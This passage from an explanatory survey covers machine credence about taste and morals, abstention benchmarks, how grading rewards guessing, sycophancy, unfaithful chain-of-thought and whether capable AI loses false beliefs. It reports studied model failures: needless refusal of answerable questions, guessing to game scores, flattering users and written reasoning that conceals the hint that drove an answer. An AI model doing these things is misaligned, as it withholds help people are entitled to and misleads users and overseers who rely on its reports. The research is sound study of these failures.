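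These accounts differ about a machine that believes Beethoven's music is better sustained. If the claim contains a hidden reference to a standard, the machine's belief is about how the two composers compare by that standard, and it can have an ordinary credence about that. On Kölbel's account, the belief is correct only relative to the machine's own perspective. A machine that has never enjoyed music may not have such a perspective, unless the preferences it absorbed from critics and raters count. On MacFarlane's account, Ann can correctly call the belief true while Bob correctly calls it untrue. If further training changed the machine's standard, it would also have to retract its earlier answers, even if it had learned nothing new about music.

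None of these accounts makes an unqualified verdict objective, in the sense that everyone with the same evidence would share it. A machine can get closer to objectivity by naming a standard. It might say that orchestras play Beethoven far more often than Berlioz, and that a listener who cares most about inventive orchestration might still prefer Berlioz. The machine's mistake in the earlier example was counting performances without saying so.

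### Morals

Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions, such as whether it is permissible to harm an innocent person to save five others, are like questions of taste.

Moral realists hold that moral questions have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. They point out that people argue about morals as if there were right answers, and that a society that approves of slavery seems mistaken, not just different. On this view, a credence of 0.7 that an act is wrong is meaningful in the same way as a credence of 0.7 in a historical date. But nobody can measure how well calibrated such moral credences are, because there is no agreed list of moral truths to compare them with.

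J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that people who make moral statements claim to describe objective facts, but that no such facts exist. They would have to be very strange, because knowing them would by itself give everyone a reason to act. Mackie also thought that different ways of life explain moral disagreement better than imperfect knowledge of moral facts does. If he is right, it is false that any given act is wrong. On the usual version of this error theory, it is also false that the act is permissible, since permission is a moral status too. A machine that was certain of the theory would have a credence of 0 in both claims. Realists answer that mathematical facts are strange as well, and that disagreement in other subjects doesn't show that those subjects lack facts.

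Expressivists think that moral statements mainly express attitudes. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer compared "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" to saying "You stole that money" in a tone of horror. On this simple version, a moral statement is neither true nor false, so no one can have a credence in it. Peter Geach objected that someone can accept "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" without disapproving of lying, so "lying is wrong" must mean something even when it expresses no disapproval. Later expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn, have tried to explain how moral statements can work in arguments and even count as true.

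In 2002, Michael Smith described another problem that uncertainty causes for expressivists. Someone may be only 60% sure that eating meat is a grave wrong and 99% sure that breaking a small promise is a minor one. Her moral judgments vary both in how sure she is and in how serious she thinks the wrong is. An attitude such as disapproval seems to have only one strength, which cannot represent both. Andrew Sepielli has replied that expressivists can use a more complicated attitude that has two strengths.

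A machine that is unsure which of these theories is right may have no overall moral credence. Suppose it gives 0.5 to realism, 0.2 to error theory and 0.3 to simple expressivism, and thinks the act has a 0.8 probability of being wrong if realism is true. Realism then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the total, and error theory contributes 0. Simple expressivism contributes no number, so the machine has to decide how to treat the remaining 0.3 before it can report a total.

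When there is no agreed standard for judging an act, an AI system can still say much that is objective about it. It can describe what the act would do to each person, explain that a rule of saving the most lives permits it and a rule against using people as tools forbids it, and report how many people accept each rule. If the system then gives a verdict, it should say which rule the verdict is based on.

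### How often models decline to answer

*AbstentionBench* tests whether language models abstain when they should, either by withholding a definite answer or by pointing out a problem with the question. Kirichenko and colleagues drew more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets and gave them to 20 models. They sorted the questions into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, answers that may have changed since the model's training, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human judges 88% of the time.

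Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters abstained on 66% of the questions where it should have, and one with 405 billion abstained on 68%. Training for reasoning made models abstain less often on such questions. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and abstention fell from 66% to 46% in one pair and from 71% to 43% in the other. The reasoning models were more accurate on the answerable questions in the same datasets.

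They also made new unanswerable questions by deleting the information at the start of mathematics problems. One problem, whose answer was 3, began by stating that a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. With that sentence deleted, only "How many bolts in total does it take?" remained. A reasoning model concluded that the question was about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

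Reasoning models often detect that a question is faulty but answer it anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) interrupted five models while they worked on unanswerable mathematics problems. Even when a model was heading for a wrong answer, it could often explain why the problem had no solution. By the end of the reasoning, probes of the models' internal activations could distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems, mostly with over 80% accuracy. When Liu and colleagues used such signals to prompt the models to stop, one model's abstention rate rose from 54% to 78%. By Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, these models represented that the question was faulty but made too little use of that information.

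The models in both studies are now old, and some of the newest have the opposite fault. *FinCutBench* (2026) asked five models 1,800 multiple-choice questions about financial events from January to September 2026. When GPT-6 Astra had to choose one of the four options, it was right 53.8% of the time, about twice the rate of random guessing. When it could also say "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time, and it was right 98.4% of the time when it did answer. Its "I don't know" replies left out a good deal of information, so a reply such as "probably B, about 50%" would have been more useful.

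In a test with satellite images, *EarthRecord* (2026) found that ten models each recognized insufficient evidence in at least 30 of 36 attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 5. But GPT-6 Astra also claimed that the evidence was insufficient in 38.8% of its attempts to recognize what an image showed, mostly without looking at an image. It declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

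A high rate of abstention therefore doesn't show that a model can tell good questions from bad ones. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested this with 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question appeared once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place, and the models could always abstain. With the correct answer present, abstention ranged from 0% to 63% across eight models. Removing it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The largest increase was 11 points, for OpenAI's Astra, which also abstained most often when the correct answer was present. Lack of knowledge explains part of this result, because a model that doesn't know the answer can't tell whether it is missing from the list.

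### Whether a model knows why it cannot answer

When a model abstains, its next step should depend on the reason. It should ask for the missing detail if the question lacks one, or look the answer up if it lacks the knowledge. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions and told them to answer, say the question was faulty or admit that they couldn't solve it. The models were better at spotting faulty questions than at admitting their own limits. On questions that need a lot of knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 for the first task and 29 for the second.

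Training a model to reason could make this worse. One large Qwen3 model scored 84.8 for admitting its limits on mathematics problems, but the version trained to reason scored 0. Ren and colleagues suggest that such a model learns to treat every proper problem as one it can solve, and so labels the question faulty when it fails. The model is then wrong about the question, which does have an answer, as well as about its own ability.

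Training can improve abstention. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning models with 83 people. The people recognized unanswerable questions more reliably, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The models tended to write more when a question was unanswerable, although they had usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. Rewarding four small models for stopping at that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened their reasoning by 44%. The training questions came from the same collections as the test questions, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of questions. Ren and colleagues trained two small models only on altered mathematics problems, which also made them better at explaining their uncertainty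 about general knowledge.

Another method changes what a model gains by abstaining. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and some value c in between for "I don't know". A model that maximizes this reward should answer only if its chance of being right is above c. In practice, ordinary training with these rewards could produce a model that always abstained. Once a model almost never tries, it has almost no successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues therefore maximize a different quantity:

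(1 − c) × log P(correct) + c × log(1 − P(wrong))

The logarithm of a number close to 0 is a very large negative number, so a model that never answers correctly gets a very low score, however few mistakes it makes. With c at 0.8, the share of wrong answers on a mathematics competition was 8.9%, compared with 79.1% for a model trained only to succeed, while the share of correct answers was just 3.1 percentage points lower. This training teaches a model to recognize when it is likely to fail, but doesn't by itself teach it to say whether the cause is the question or its own ability.

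### Answers that name their standard

*AbstentionBench* treats abstaining as the right response to a subjective question, which it defines as one whose correct answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience. Asked whether Beethoven is better than Berlioz, an AI system could answer "Beethoven" without stating a standard. It could also reply "That is subjective", which is true but gives no information about either composer. A third reply, "Orchestras play Beethoven more often, so by that measure he ranks higher", can be checked and stays the same whichever composer the user prefers.

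The benchmark's scoring is broader than its definition of abstention, because the judge is told to also count replies that say there is no single objective answer and then offer several perspectives. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a model asked to name the most innovative living inventor said that the choice depends on the criteria and then discussed several people. But a reply that names one standard and uses it to give a firm verdict, without warning that the question is subjective, could count as a failure. The benchmark therefore can't measure whether a model handles standards well, since a vague disclaimer can score higher than a precise judgment.

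The subjective group also mixes different problems. One of its questions asks for film recommendations based on the user's personal data. That question mainly lacks information, which the model could get by asking which films the user likes. For moral dilemmas, the correct response under the benchmark is to answer when one choice is generally accepted and to abstain when the choice is ambiguous. This is a reasonable way to avoid taking sides, but it relies on agreement, which can be wrong, as it was when most people in some societies accepted slavery.

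A machine that names its standard can still choose one to suit a particular verdict. It could compare composers by number of performances to favour Beethoven, or by orchestration to favour Berlioz. One safeguard is to use the standard the user has in mind, if that is clear from the conversation. Another is to try several plausible standards and report whether the verdict changes, much as Fine tests a vague statement against every acceptable boundary. Beethoven is a better composer than a child after three piano lessons by any standard that anyone would seriously propose, so a machine can say so without qualification. The verdict on Beethoven and Berlioz does change with the standard, so the machine should say which standards rank each composer higher.

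*Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that should have abstained has often answered a different question from the one the user asked. For instance, it may treat a question about taste as a question about public opinion. The paper's method uses the model's written reasoning to reconstruct the question it seems to answer, and tells the model to abstain if this differs too much from the original. The method made better decisions about when to abstain than five other methods in 33 of 36 comparisons. With a question of taste, though, a model that detects a substitution can instead tell the user which question it answered, so that the user can decide whether it was the one they meant.

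## How training and grading produce false answers and overconfidence

Language models often answer questions they should decline, and they can sound as sure of a guess as of something they know. This is partly because of how developers train and test them. Pre-training rewards probable text, and later training rewards answers that a grader marks correct or a user likes. Either can lead a model to say false things. The model may believe what it says, or it may have sensible credences and still assert something false.

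### Probable text and true text

Pre-training maximizes likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to its training text. Lopez-Paz argues that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Improbable things happen every day, such as somebody winning the lottery, and a falsehood becomes probable if the training text repeats it often enough.

If the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin" fills much of a model's training text, pre-training rewards the model for repeating it. A careful person would check whether newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias agreed, and would reject the claim if the biggest source made it but all the others contradicted it.

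The point about rare events is weaker. A model that gives each lottery ticket a chance of one in a hundred million has made no mistake, even about the winning ticket. Once it reads a report of the draw, it can give the winner's name a high probability.

A model can also fit its training data perfectly for the wrong reason. In a well-known example that Lopez-Paz uses, most of the training photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand. An image classifier can learn that green means "cow", memorize the few exceptions, and label every training photograph correctly. It then mislabels new photographs of cows on beaches.

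He proposes testing a language model's answers for invariance:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant details might change its answer.
2. Put the question again from each perspective. For a set of symptoms, these might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist.
3. Ask the model what the answers have in common, and keep only that.
4. Abstain if they have nothing in common.

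This is a sketch with no experiment to support it. Lopez-Paz helped develop an earlier method that built invariance into the training of classifiers, but researchers found little evidence that it beat ordinary training. He hopes language models will do better because their written reasoning can reveal where two answers diverge.

He accepts that a myth repeated throughout the model's training text would pass the test, because all the perspectives come from that one model. He also accepts that someone has to decide which perspectives count. For example, a model told to answer as a flat-earther will change its answer about the shape of the Earth, but that doesn't make the shape uncertain.

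The main objection is that a model trained on enough data would encounter every pattern in every setting, and so learn what is invariant without a special test. Lopez-Paz replies that new settings keep arising, so people will always use models partly outside the range of their training. The objection also holds only if the extra data is varied. Another billion copies of the Berlin sentence would make the model worse, but a few independent encyclopedias might correct it. Real training text already comes from many sources, though, which is presumably why models know the capital of France.

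If the model trained on the Berlin sentence also booked trains to Berlin for people visiting the French capital, it would have a false belief as well as making a false assertion, because it would be using the falsehood to reason and act.

### Why flawless text can still produce errors

A model can make mistakes even if its training text contains none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Plausible falsehoods like these are called hallucinations.

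Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by comparing writing valid statements with judging whether a statement is valid. They show that a model that is good at writing valid statements can also judge validity well, so writing valid statements is at least as hard as judging them.

To turn a model into a judge, give it a mixture in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Let V be the set of all valid statements and E the set of all plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The result is then:

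err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

The terms are:

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_judge is the share of the mixture that the judge gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
- δ measures poor calibration. Take all the statements that the judge accepts, and compare how often they occur in the model's own writing and in the training text. The difference is δ.

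The proof counts the judge's two kinds of mistake:

1. The judge accepts some errors. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors that the judge accepts is no greater than the probability that the model writes one of them.
2. The judge rejects some valid text. The share it rejects differs by at most δ from the probability that the model itself writes something the judge would reject. Such writing consists of errors and of valid statements. There are at most |V| of these valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they contribute at most |V|/|E|.
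3. Adding the two shares gives at most err + |V|/|E| + δ. Half the mixture is valid and half is not, so the two shares also add up to 2 × err_judge. Rearranging gives the result.

For example, suppose the judge gets 10% of the mixture wrong, there are 200 errors for every valid statement, and δ is 0.01. The model's error rate is then at least 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.01 = 0.185, or 18.5%.

### The birthday example

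Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it has never read. Alan Turing found a method that can estimate what share of the birthdays people ask about will be new to the model. If 20% of the examples in a sample are facts that occur exactly once, about 20% of the next examples will be facts that the sample doesn't contain.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could memorize the birthdays that appear once, so its errors may be about other people. The share of birthdays that appear once matters because it indicates how many others are missing from the text.

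The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. With N training examples, a singleton share s (the share that appear once) and 364 wrong dates for each person, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s is 20% and δ is 0, the minimum error rate is about 19% for a billion examples but about 8% for a million. The paper also describes a perfectly calibrated method whose error rate is barely above s when N is large, so the bound is close to the best possible.

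The theorem assumes that the training text has no errors, the facts have no pattern, each fact can be written in only one way, and test questions come from the same source as the training examples. Mistakes in the text, or several ways to write a fact, would probably increase the error rate. A useful pattern, such as names that suggest which country people come from, would reduce it.

The bound also depends on calibration, so a model that always says "I don't know" can have an error rate of zero. Suppose 10% of the replies in the training text are "I don't know". The model gives that reply every time, so δ is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. As a judge, it accepts "I don't know" and rejects the other 90% of valid replies. Those make up 45% of the mixture, so the bound is 2 × 0.45 − 0.9 = 0, ignoring the small term. The model never errs, but it imitates its training text badly. A question-and-answer database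 that returns "I don't know" for any question it doesn't contain can avoid errors in the same way, so the theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable for AI systems in general.

Models tend to be well calibrated just after pre-training. If a model systematically gave the statements it favours too much or too little probability, simply rescaling its probabilities would improve its predictions, and training would normally make that correction. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that it was well calibrated after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage of training by reward.

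Lopez-Paz describes a way prediction training can itself cause overconfidence. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, which is 0.67 for a probability of 0.51 and 0.01 for 0.99. If every training example has one definite answer, a model can keep lowering its penalty by becoming more confident, even after it gets every example right. The effect should be strongest when a model sees the same examples many times and can memorize them, because unjustified confidence on new text raises the penalty. It is therefore compatible with what OpenAI found.

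In the birthday case, the model's belief may be reasonable. A model that has never read someone's birthday is right to give each date a credence of about 1/365, which doesn't amount to believing that the birthday is 3 July. The falsehood arises when the model states one date as fact. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, which suggests that it had no settled belief.

Other errors come from the design of the model. An early kind of language model predicted each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it used only "out of", so it had no basis for choosing between "her" and "his". If both beginnings were equally common, it was wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 said in ten trials that "DEEPSEEK" contains either two or three Ds. The model receives the word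 as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as separate letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

### How grading rewards guessing

After pre-training, developers could train a model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Guessing therefore scores higher than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

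Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions and both know 60 of the answers. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses, with a one-in-four chance of being right each time, and gets 10 more right and 30 wrong. The first scores 60 and the second 70, so a leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks the less reliable model higher.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions, an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with invented facts. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests will not help much while the main tests reward guessing.

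They suggest choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the question, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. The average score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is above t. If t is 0.9, the penalty for an error is 9 points. A model that answers with a 95% chance of being right gains 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average. At 90% it gains nothing, and at 80% it loses a point. In the test of 100 questions, the guessing model's score would fall from 70 to −200, and the other model's would stay at 60.

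Stating the threshold matters because no single threshold is correct for every question. A wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong answer in a pub quiz. If a model is told how serious an error would be, it can be cautious about the dose and take more risks in the quiz. Otherwise, it has to assume how serious the error would be.

This argument shows that guessing is rewarded, but it doesn't show that this incentive explains all the false answers people see. Experiments do show that changing the reward changes how models behave.

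### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with its confidence q. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Their method, called RLCR, subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is:

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

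The last term is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its real chance of being right. Its average score is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. For example, if an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model scores 0.49 on average by reporting 70% and 0.40 by reporting 100%.

The reward for correctness keeps a model from benefiting by deliberately answering wrong. With the Brier score alone, a model could give an answer it knew was wrong, report a confidence of 0, and get a perfect score. Under RLCR that earns 0, which is less than any honest attempt with some chance of success would earn on average. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic penalty would bring the problem back, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong one.

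Damani and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. This calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary right-or-wrong training and 0.03 after RLCR. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%.

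The model with ordinary training was wrong on 37% of the questions, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37. A model that claimed complete certainty every time would get the same numbers. Asking this model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered the calibration error only to 0.34, so changing the reward reduced the error much more than asking did.

The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error averaged 0.40 before this training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR, which is still large. The model also sometimes gave incompatible answers to the same question in different attempts, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

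Arora and colleagues found another weakness when they trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base with RLCR. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition peaked early and then fell, while its Brier score kept improving. One possible reason is that the formula gives the model less incentive to get better at problems it usually fails. Raising the chance of success on a hard problem from 10% to 20% increases the ordinary reward by 0.10 but p² by only 0.03.

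### Rewarding a graceful failure

GracefulRL, a method from Arora and colleagues, rewards a model for abstaining and doesn't require it to state its confidence. With this method, wrong answers on the AIME mathematics competition fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while success fell by 3.1 percentage points. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on five values of c, the reward for abstaining, at the same time, each with its own instruction. They instructed the model to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer when c = 0, and to be quite careful and avoid guessing when c = 0.8.

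Both error rates come from the same trained model, with the same knowledge of mathematics, under different instructions. The model could therefore have withheld most of the wrong answers it gave under the optimistic instruction.

The model still seems to have been less cautious under the careful instruction than the reward required. If abstaining is worth 0.8, answering should raise the expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 80%. Under the optimistic instruction, 79.1% of the answers were wrong, so success was at most 20.9%. Success under the careful instruction was therefore at most 17.8%. The careful model answered 8.9% of the problems wrongly, so it was right on no more than two thirds of those it answered.

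The logarithms in the training formula explain how this can happen. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem whenever it tries, and can't improve. It would maximize its average reward by never trying. But the formula penalizes never succeeding so heavily that the best policy is to try 29% of the time, which leads to an error 20% of the time. In general, the formula's best policy keeps the chance of an error on each problem at or below 1 − c. The penalty for never succeeding prevents the model from giving up altogether during training, but it also leads the model to guess sometimes.

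The caution carried over to questions outside mathematics. On AbstentionBench, Arora and colleagues used a score that penalizes both missed and needless abstentions, where 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.47 with c at 0.2 to 0.68 with c at 0.8. A similar model that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions scored 0.59.

Partial credit for playing safe made a small Qwen3 model both safer and more successful at Minesweeper, a game in which the player uncovers squares while avoiding mines. When the model earned a reward of 0.5 for running out of turns without hitting a mine, it cleared the board in 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. When it was rewarded only for clearing the board, it did so in 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. Without the partial credit, it hit most of the mines late in the game, when a safe move could no longer lead to a win but a gamble might.

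### Knowing more and guessing less

Tests that penalize errors now exist for the leading models too. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, collected 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The testing company Artificial Analysis, where they work, released a harder version in October 2026 by removing questions that had become too easy. It reports three measures:

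- Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't get right. The rest are partial answers and abstentions.
- The net score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100.

A different model leads on each measure on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, at 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%.

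The most accurate model is therefore not the one least likely to answer wrongly when it doesn't know. Claude Fable 5.1's net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 69% of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly.

An improvement in accuracy can hide an increase in guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, on the older set of questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but among the questions the model didn't get right, the share it tried to answer rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The two changes cancelled out in the overall score.

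The net score also depends on a judgement about how bad errors are. Deducting one point per error corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. With no deduction, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 59. With a deduction of 9 points, which corresponds to a 90% threshold, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about −130 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 18. A user might reasonably choose Fable if they can easily check the answers and Carbon if they can't.

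None of these measures distinguishes a false belief from a bad guess. A model that confidently misremembers a date has a false belief. If it guesses wrong among several dates it thinks equally likely, only its answer is false. Asking the question repeatedly can help tell the two apart, because a guess is more likely to change. Penalties for errors discourage guessing but don't address false beliefs that the model holds with high confidence.

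### Flattery

When people's ratings determine the reward, a model can learn to agree with its users. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's views to a correct one.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, a few days after releasing it. The new version praised bad ideas and endorsed users' doubts and anger. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another reward that limited flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and users in a trial had liked it, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

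The problem continued after that update. The reasoning models that Sathyanathan and colleagues tested in 2026 challenged false claims less often when the user sounded more certain. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the model again, so a developer who follows user ratings has a commercial reason to keep the flattery. Many of these cases concern quarrels and personal conduct, where it can be hard to call an endorsement false, but a judgment isn't objective if it depends on who is asking.

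Changing an answer after a user objects is not always flattery, because an objection can be evidence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in its answer, and users object to 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. By Bayes's rule, its credence after an objection should be:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.75

The model should become less confident but keep its answer. If it apologizes and adopts the user's answer, either it has given the objection far too much weight or it is saying something it doesn't believe.

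One way to test whether a model changed its belief when it gave way to a user is to ask the same question in a new conversation, or to say that the rejected answer came from somebody else. If the model returns to its original answer, what it learned in training hasn't changed, and the flattery affected only what it said to that user. But its belief may still have changed temporarily, since Ward and colleagues found that a model's truthfulness can depend on what came earlier in a conversation. Using a probe to read the model's internal numbers just before it gave way would provide better evidence, if the probe worked reliably.

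### Reasoning towards a chosen answer

When a model writes out its reasoning, it may be justifying an answer it had already reached for another reason, so the reasoning may not show people how the model got its answer.

Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They showed two early chatbots multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A. On the next question, the models often chose A even when it was wrong and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points.

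Models trained to reason also do this. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. These models are old, and the rates for current ones may be different.

If a probe can predict a model's final answer before the model has written any reasoning, that suggests the reasoning didn't produce the answer. This isn't conclusive, because a person can also start with a hunch and then check it honestly. A better test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) did this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly between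 tasks.

A model that follows a hint may sincerely believe the answer. Hints are often right, so a hint can be good evidence, and the answer may be true. But the model's account of why it chose the answer is false. This is a problem for Lopez-Paz's invariance test. Lopez-Paz wants to compare the reasoning behind a model's different answers, and notes that this works only if the written reasoning is faithful. If one hint had decided all the answers, they would agree, and the arguments for them might never mention the hint.

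## Whether a more capable system would lose its false beliefs

Even if developers stopped rewarding guesses and flattery, a model could still learn falsehoods from its training text. Some people expect this problem to shrink as AI improves, because a capable enough system would find and correct its own mistakes. Step by step, the argument is:

1. True beliefs help a system achieve almost any goal.
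2. Facts are connected, so a false belief conflicts with many true ones.
3. Capable systems notice such conflicts and repair them.
4. So a system loses its false beliefs as it becomes more capable.

### The value of information

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and to act more like the rational agents of economic theory, unless their designers prevent it. A rational agent chooses the action with the best average result, weighting each possible result by how likely it believes that result to be. Mistakes about the world therefore make it worse at achieving its goals, whatever they are.

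I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a reasoner that follows Bayes's rule and chooses the action with the best average result never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the theorem in an unpublished note and Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

Suppose a delivery system can send a lorry over a mountain pass or along a valley road. Compared with the road, the pass saves 10 hours if it is open and loses 10 if snow has closed it. With a credence of 0.6 that the pass is open, the system expects to save 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 hours by choosing the pass. If it first checks a free camera, it can take the pass when it is open and the valley road when it is closed. It then expects to save 0.6 × 10 = 6 hours, which is 4 more than without the camera. Checking can't make the expected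 result worse, because the system could always ignore the camera and act as before.

The theorem has exceptions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted version clearly false. For instance, gathering evidence can be harmful if it changes the available options, as when an insurer will cover a house only if nobody has surveyed it. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for reasoners whose credences are ranges rather than single numbers.

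A bigger problem for the argument is that the reasoner uses its own credences to estimate what information is worth. If the delivery system has a credence of 0.99 that the pass is open, it expects the camera to save only six minutes. If it is certain that the pass is open, it expects the camera to save no time, even on a day when the pass is closed. A system therefore sees the least reason to check the beliefs it is surest of, even when they are false. It also has no reason to check beliefs that affect none of its decisions. For example, the delivery system could keep a false belief about a town's charter indefinitely because the belief doesn't affect its deliveries.

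### Trying to make an AI believe the Earth is flat

In *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that facts are connected. They imagine developers who train a model on text in which only flat-earthers discuss the shape of the Earth. The model might genuinely believe that the Earth is flat, but they expect it to lose this belief as it gets better at prediction, because so many other facts depend on the Earth being round. For example, distant ships sink below the horizon, and Eratosthenes calculated the Earth's circumference from shadows more than 2,000 years ago. To protect the false belief, the developers would have to keep the model from learning about trigonometry and tides, which would cripple it.

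Distances between cities would also reveal the mistake. Flat-earth maps usually have the North Pole at the centre. Two cities on the equator, a quarter of the way round the world from each other, are each about 10,000 kilometres from the pole. Their directions from the pole are at right angles, so on the flat map they are 10,000 × √2, or about 14,100, kilometres apart. The real distance is about 10,000 kilometres, which anyone could estimate from flight times.

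Yudkowsky and Soares think that a capable mind's belief that the Earth is round results from general abilities, such as noticing surprises and testing explanations, and isn't an entry in a table that someone could overwrite. A scientist who forgot that the Earth is round would therefore rediscover it. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a far-future civilization with a deep understanding of minds could build an excellent predictor that wrongly believed the Earth was flat, but they don't expect this to work for a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods.

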